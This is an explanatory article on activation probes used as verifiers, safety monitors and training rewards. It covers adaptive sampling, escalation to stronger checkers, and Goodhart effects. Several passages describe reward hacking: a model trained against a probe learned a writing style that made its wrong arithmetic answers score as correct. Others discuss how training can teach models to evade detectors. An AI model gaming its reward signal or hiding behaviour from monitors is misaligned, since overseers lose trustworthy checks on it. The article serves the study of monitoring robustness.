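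A second probe, trained to estimate whether the answer was correct, was overconfident. Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions that the model can't solve, which the method assumes don't exist. Such questions also make correctness an awkward target for a stopping rule, because a good probe will never score them highly and the model will keep thinking until it runs out of tokens. A probe that predicts whether the answer will stay the same can stop the model once further thinking is pointless. On GPQA, this probe cut the most thinking when the reasoning was long and when the model got the question wrong anyway.

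### Drawing another sample only when it is worth the cost

The simplest adaptive version of best-of-N draws samples until one passes a threshold. A more careful rule compares the likely gain with the cost:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the verifier scores them.
2. The software estimates how much another batch would improve the best score.
3. If the expected gain is greater than the cost, the model writes another batch.
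4. Otherwise, the software returns the best answer so far.

To put the gain on a common scale, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each score with its rank. Let u be the share of all the answers the model could write to this question that would score below the best one so far. A new sample beats the best one with probability 1 − u, and when it does, it improves the rank by (1 − u)/2 on average. This gives

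expected gain from one more sample = (1 − u)²/2

If u is 0.8, the expected gain is 0.02. If u is 0.95, it is only about 0.001. With a cost of 0.005 per sample, sampling is worthwhile until u reaches 0.9. For a batch of n samples, the expected gain is

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(n+1))/(n + 1)

Drawing samples one at a time wastes the fewest, but the user has to wait for each in turn. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches and penalize waiting time as well as samples. If u is 0.8 after the first batch, four more samples have an expected gain of 0.066. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per sample and 0.01 per second of waiting. If the first batch took two seconds, the second will probably take about as long, for a total penalty of 0.04, so it is worth drawing. If the first took six seconds, the penalty would be 0.08, and the software should stop. In simulations, this rule matched the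 quality of ordinary best-of-N with a lower combined penalty for samples and waiting time.

Because the rule uses ranks, it needs a good estimate of u but not a calibrated probability that an answer is right. The drawback is that if all the model's answers to a question are wrong, one of them will still rank near the top, and the software will stop and return it.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on choices in which people could reject every answer. A score above zero then means that an answer is acceptable, not just better than the others. The system draws answers in small batches and stops when one scores above a threshold. In an experiment on text about films, a strict setting returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N, and a setting tuned for speed was 22% faster. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable answers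 more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

Both studies used reward models. Jacobson and colleagues review earlier adaptive versions of best-of-N, and none of those they describe uses an activation probe to score finished answers and decide whether to draw more. The closest ones use activations differently, for example by keeping the sample whose early activations agree best with the others'. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) trains the model to estimate its own confidence in a single pass, uses that estimate to decide when to stop sampling, and reports better results than the usual methods for the same number of samples. A well-calibrated probe could plausibly be used in the same way, but the size of the gain is unknown.

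### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger checker

An escalation rule uses two thresholds:

1. The probe scores every case.
2. If the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, the software accepts the probe's verdict.
3. If the score is between them, a more expensive checker decides.

The average cost per case is

probe's cost + (share of cases sent × checker's cost)

Since a probe costs almost nothing, sending 10% of equally long cases costs about a tenth as much as checking everything.

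In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested escalation from a probe to a stronger checker on conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their probe reads a 70B Llama model's activations and uses about a million times less compute than language models that performed similarly. It isn't accurate enough to work alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, it catches 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

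The combined system sends the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then averages the model's score with the probe's. It often performed as well as the language model alone at a half to a third of the cost. With a fine-tuned 8B Llama model as the checker, for example, sending 40% of the cases worked as well as sending them all. Combining the probe with a checker weaker than the probe also worked better than either alone, which suggests that they make different errors. With the strongest checker, a 70B model, the combination saved money but was not more accurate.

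McKenzie and colleagues sent the stronger checker the cases with probe scores closest to the median, because their probe was not well calibrated. This rule fixes the share of cases sent, and therefore the compute used, but not the error rate. It suits their test sets, in which exactly half the conversations were high-stakes. If only 1% were, nearly all the cases near the median would be ordinary, and the software would have to send cases with much higher scores.

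In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They combined the error rates from nine test sets into one figure, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% |
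| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |

The selected probe takes weighted averages over short stretches of text and keeps the highest. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending Flash more than the optimal share of cases made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the cases it scored with confidence. But the error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

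Kramár and colleagues report that a combined system costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash. But sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, if the requests were equally long. The requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, since the test requests ranged from short questions to about a million tokens. Alternatively, the two figures may come from different settings.

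The same experiments show that a threshold can easily fail on a new kind of input. One probe, which added up the highest values in the text, wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary short requests. At the same threshold, it flagged 82% of harmless requests that were mostly over 900,000 tokens long. The highest of a million values is likely to be greater than the highest of a hundred, even if nothing in the text is harmful. A monitor that scores an answer by its highest-scoring token could have a milder form of this problem with long answers.

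Neither escalation study tested false claims, for which the stronger checker might be a web search. The main risk would be confident false beliefs, which the probes of Cheang and colleagues detected poorly. Many of these beliefs would probably score as true and so never trigger a search.

Google has deployed misuse probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it more urgent to improve and deploy activation monitors because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

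## Does the probe still work after optimisation against it?

Researchers measure a probe's accuracy on a model's ordinary outputs. When a developer uses the probe to choose outputs or train the model, the outputs are no longer ordinary, because this process favours high scores. Some outputs score well only because the probe is wrong about them. If these become common enough, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

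Best-of-N and training put different kinds of pressure on a probe. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so every candidate is something the model could have written anyway. Training changes the model's weights, so the model may start to write things it would almost never have written before, and its activations for a given text can change too.

### How far best-of-N shifts the outputs

The usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence between the outputs that best-of-N returns and the model's ordinary outputs. The standard expression is

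shift = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula for the shift, let u be the probability that a random sample from the model scores lower than a given output. A single sample is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. Best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by N × u^(N − 1), because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The shift is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs returned. For those outputs, log u averages −1/N, so the shift is log N − (N − 1)/N.

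The shift is about 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 32 samples and about 4.5 with 256. On a geometric average, selection makes the returned output roughly 12 times as likely as it was without selection for 32 samples, and 95 times for 256. Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 nats, so even 60,000 samples produce a shift of only about 10.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that these figures are upper limits. The formula is exact only when no two outputs tie. If a model can write only two answers, each half the time, the shift can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is also approximate for the Goodfire system, which votes on the type of intervention before a probe picks one.

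### When the true score falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the shift grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Its preferences served as labels for training smaller reward models, and the researchers then used those smaller models to select outputs. The score from the large model counted as true quality. For best-of-N, it followed

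true score = d × (α − βd), where d = √shift

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1.0 when the shift is 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and drops to 0.66 at 10 nats. The score the smaller model gives keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

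Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, half of any improvement in the score is real, so the true quality still rises, but more slowly. A fall requires errors concentrated among the highest scores, like those that made best-of-N fail in the Merrow example. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as a possible cause. If longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

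More labels allow more selection before the true score peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed quality,

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the shift, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the question. When K is 4.5 nats, even a perfect verifier can't improve average quality by more than about 3σ. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples, the best gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). This growth is so slow that a developer needs many times more labels to raise the best gain noticeably.

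Both studies used reward models, so it is hard to say where a probe's performance would peak. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation, which suggests that a small probe would withstand less. But their small reward models had to interpret the text themselves, while a probe uses the activations of a much larger model. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a simple probe can represent fewer wrong rules that happen to fit its training data. In their experiment, the share of errors repaired was still rising at 256 candidates, so any peak for those probes and that model must be beyond that number.

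Selection can fail without any peak if the internal signal never predicted success well. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The signal came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. In a small pilot, some features seemed to be associated with success. The researchers then sampled several short sequences of actions and chose those with the highest feature score.

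The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choice. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the study involved no training. The feature also differs from the probes discussed so far, which were trained on thousands of labelled outcomes. The result is still a reason not to choose a feature because it looks meaningful and then assume that more of it is better.

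### Training with a frozen copy

The most direct way to use a probe in training is to send gradients through it, which tells the optimiser how each weight in the language model affects the score. The optimiser can then raise the score by moving the activations along the probe's direction, without improving the text. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, accepts that this simple approach makes a probe stop working. More generally, developers can train a model so that detectors lose accuracy.

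Reinforcement learning uses only the probe's scores, so it does not need gradients through the probe. But if the probe runs on the activations of the model being trained, its score for the same passage can change as the model changes.

Prasad and colleagues prevented this by giving each passage to a frozen copy of the original model and running the probes on that copy. The score then depends only on the text, so the model in training can't get a higher reward by changing its activations unless it also changes what it writes. But it can still learn to write text that the probes score wrongly. A probe on a frozen copy is in effect a reward model that takes text as input, so the problem that Gao and colleagues measured remains.

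### Did Goodfire's probes survive?

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the two grading probes, which had served as the reward, still worked on the trained model's activations. The trained model wrote 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim, and the probes chose among them using activations from either the trained model or the frozen original. The chosen interventions repaired 55.3% of the caught errors with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the original's, averaged over three seeds. A developer can therefore use the trained model's activations and doesn't need to keep the original in memory.

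The nearly equal results are encouraging, but this test could not have revealed much damage to the probe. Choosing among 32 interventions adds only about three points after training, so even a badly damaged probe might have produced a total close to 55%. A more informative test would use each set of activations to rank the untrained model's interventions, where selection makes a much larger difference.

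The two monitoring probes also kept working. With the interventions kept out of the text, they caught 61% of false claims after training, compared with 62% before, and false alarms hardly increased. However, the reward did not include the monitoring probes, so these figures show that a monitor can keep working after training on related probes, but not that it would keep working if it were the target itself.

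There is also little sign that the model learned to fool the grading probes with its text. Gemini's own grades improved greatly over training, and the share of errors fixed was still rising at the end. The total share repaired did fall from about 56% to 52% over the last 60 steps. This is probably because the model was retracting fewer claims and correcting more, and corrections are harder to get right, though the fall looks a little like the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

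Other parts of the training probably helped. The model got no extra reward for pushing a correction's score above 0.95, and copies of the original Gemma rejected unreadable or vague interventions. Another penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference version, but the researchers replaced that reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the total change had no fixed limit. The finished model's next-token probabilities differed from the original's by 24% to 31% more on false claims than on true ones. This is the desired pattern, but the results varied widely.

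In their shorter account, Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The experiment can't show this, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It does support a narrower claim that, at least for this task and this amount of training, writing better interventions was easier than writing bad ones that fooled the probes.

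Goodfire reports that the probes kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But the experiment covered only one behaviour in one model with 12 billion parameters, over 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change the result. A more capable model might find ways to fool the probes that Gemma did not. The behaviour also matters, because a model that doesn't know a fact can usually earn reward honestly by retracting the claim. When honesty reduces the reward, as when admitting a failure lowers the score for a task, fooling the probe may be an easier way to earn reward.

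### A probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, reports a very different result. The project used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with this program's score as the reward, then fitted a linear probe to activations at the end of the model's reasoning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.982 overall and about 0.93 within individual problems. Using it to choose among 16 samples raised accuracy to 67.0%, from 54.9% with one sample.

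Next, they made the probe's score the only reward and trained for 100 steps. One run started from the model already trained with the checking program, and the other started from an earlier version without that training. The table shows the average scores from the probe and the program. The program gives 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in a valid format.

| Step | Trained start: probe | Trained start: program | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: program |
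|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

By the end, the probe rated nearly every solution as correct, though most were wrong. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in one run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the other.

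The probe had partly learned to recognise a style of writing. In the solutions that Yeung and Ramaswamy used to fit it, phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore" were more common when the answer was right. Before the probe was used as the reward, 15% of solutions had at least three of the seven markers of this style that they counted. After the run from the earlier start, every solution had at least three, and the markers were no longer clearly related to correctness. In one wrong answer, the model was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68 and gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

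The probe in this experiment also read a frozen copy, but Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every round. Keeping the original copy throughout might not have prevented the failure, because the misleading style is in the text and any copy would read it. The two experiments differ in several other ways that could explain the opposite results:

| | Goodfire | Countdown |
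|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| What the probe reads | The whole intervention | One token |
| Other checks in the reward | Readability, specificity, type of action | None |
| Copy that supplies activations | Always the original | Replaced every round |

Goodfire also trained its probes on more than 600,000 graded interventions, which probably gave them many more examples of confident, well-written mistakes. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them kept Goodfire's probes working.

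Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried using the probe alongside the checking program. In one version, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's to get the reward, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In another, they used the probe to choose four of every eight solutions for the model to learn from, and the program supplied the reward. Neither version collapsed. Accuracy was 2.8 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than with the program alone, but neither gain was significant when the analysis used one solution per problem. Both methods also need a reliable checker, which developers lack in the tasks where a probe would be most useful.

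The reward experiments used only the 0.5-billion-parameter model, one game and one training algorithm. The probe also worked well on a model three times as large, but it was not tested as a reward there. The collapse shows that a very accurate probe can fail as a training reward even when it works well as a selector. The experiments are too narrow to show how often this would happen with larger models or better probes.

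### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Probes are a tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Many AI safety researchers hope to use such tools to check whether a model is safe. Some of them call training a model against these tools "the most forbidden technique", because they fear that if a developer penalises whatever a probe detects, the model will keep the same bad behaviour in a form the probe misses.

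A frozen copy blocks the most direct route to this outcome but does not remove the danger. If the model happens to write a false claim that the probe scores as true, training makes similar claims more likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The developer might not notice, because the probe's scores would look excellent.

Another objection to using a good probe in training applies even if the probe still seems to work afterwards. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers need interpretability tools as a held-out test of whether a model is aligned. Using the tools in training would make that test much less informative, just as an exam is less informative when students have practised on its questions. The commenter mainly objects to the prospect of Goodfire helping leading AI companies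 use these tools in training, rather than to research as such.

McGrath bases his reply partly on experiments, in which simple methods fail but the frozen copy has held up so far. He thinks ruling out the whole approach now would stop researchers from finding safe versions. For the problem of the held-out test, he suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run millions of times, so they need to use little compute. Developers test a finished model much less often, so they can use slower, more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate its activations. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them to train a leading model.

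*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a more limited case. Several safety groups already work on these methods. The post leaves open whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but argues that they could be very helpful and that nobody will find out without research. In another LessWrong discussion, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a commenter agrees that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward would make matters worse, and expects that a general theory could separate good ways from terrible ones, but doubts that Goodfire's work will lead to it.

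Both sides accept that simple training against a probe can ruin it, and both want a reliable test unspoiled by training. Much of their disagreement is about whether separate tools would be independent. Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so text or activations that mislead one may mislead another. Its own monitoring probes survived training on the grading probes, but all four learned from Gemini's labels and read the same one or two layers, so they are not a strong example of independence.

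A developer can also use a test that doesn't rely on activations to check whether the probe still works. In the Countdown run that started well, the checking program revealed the failure by about step 40, when the probe's score was rising but the program's was not. For factual claims, an outside grader with web search could check a sample. At the search price Prasad and colleagues quote, grading 1,000 interventions every 20 steps would cost about $630 over a 360-step run. To be independent, the grader should not be the model that labelled the probe's training data.
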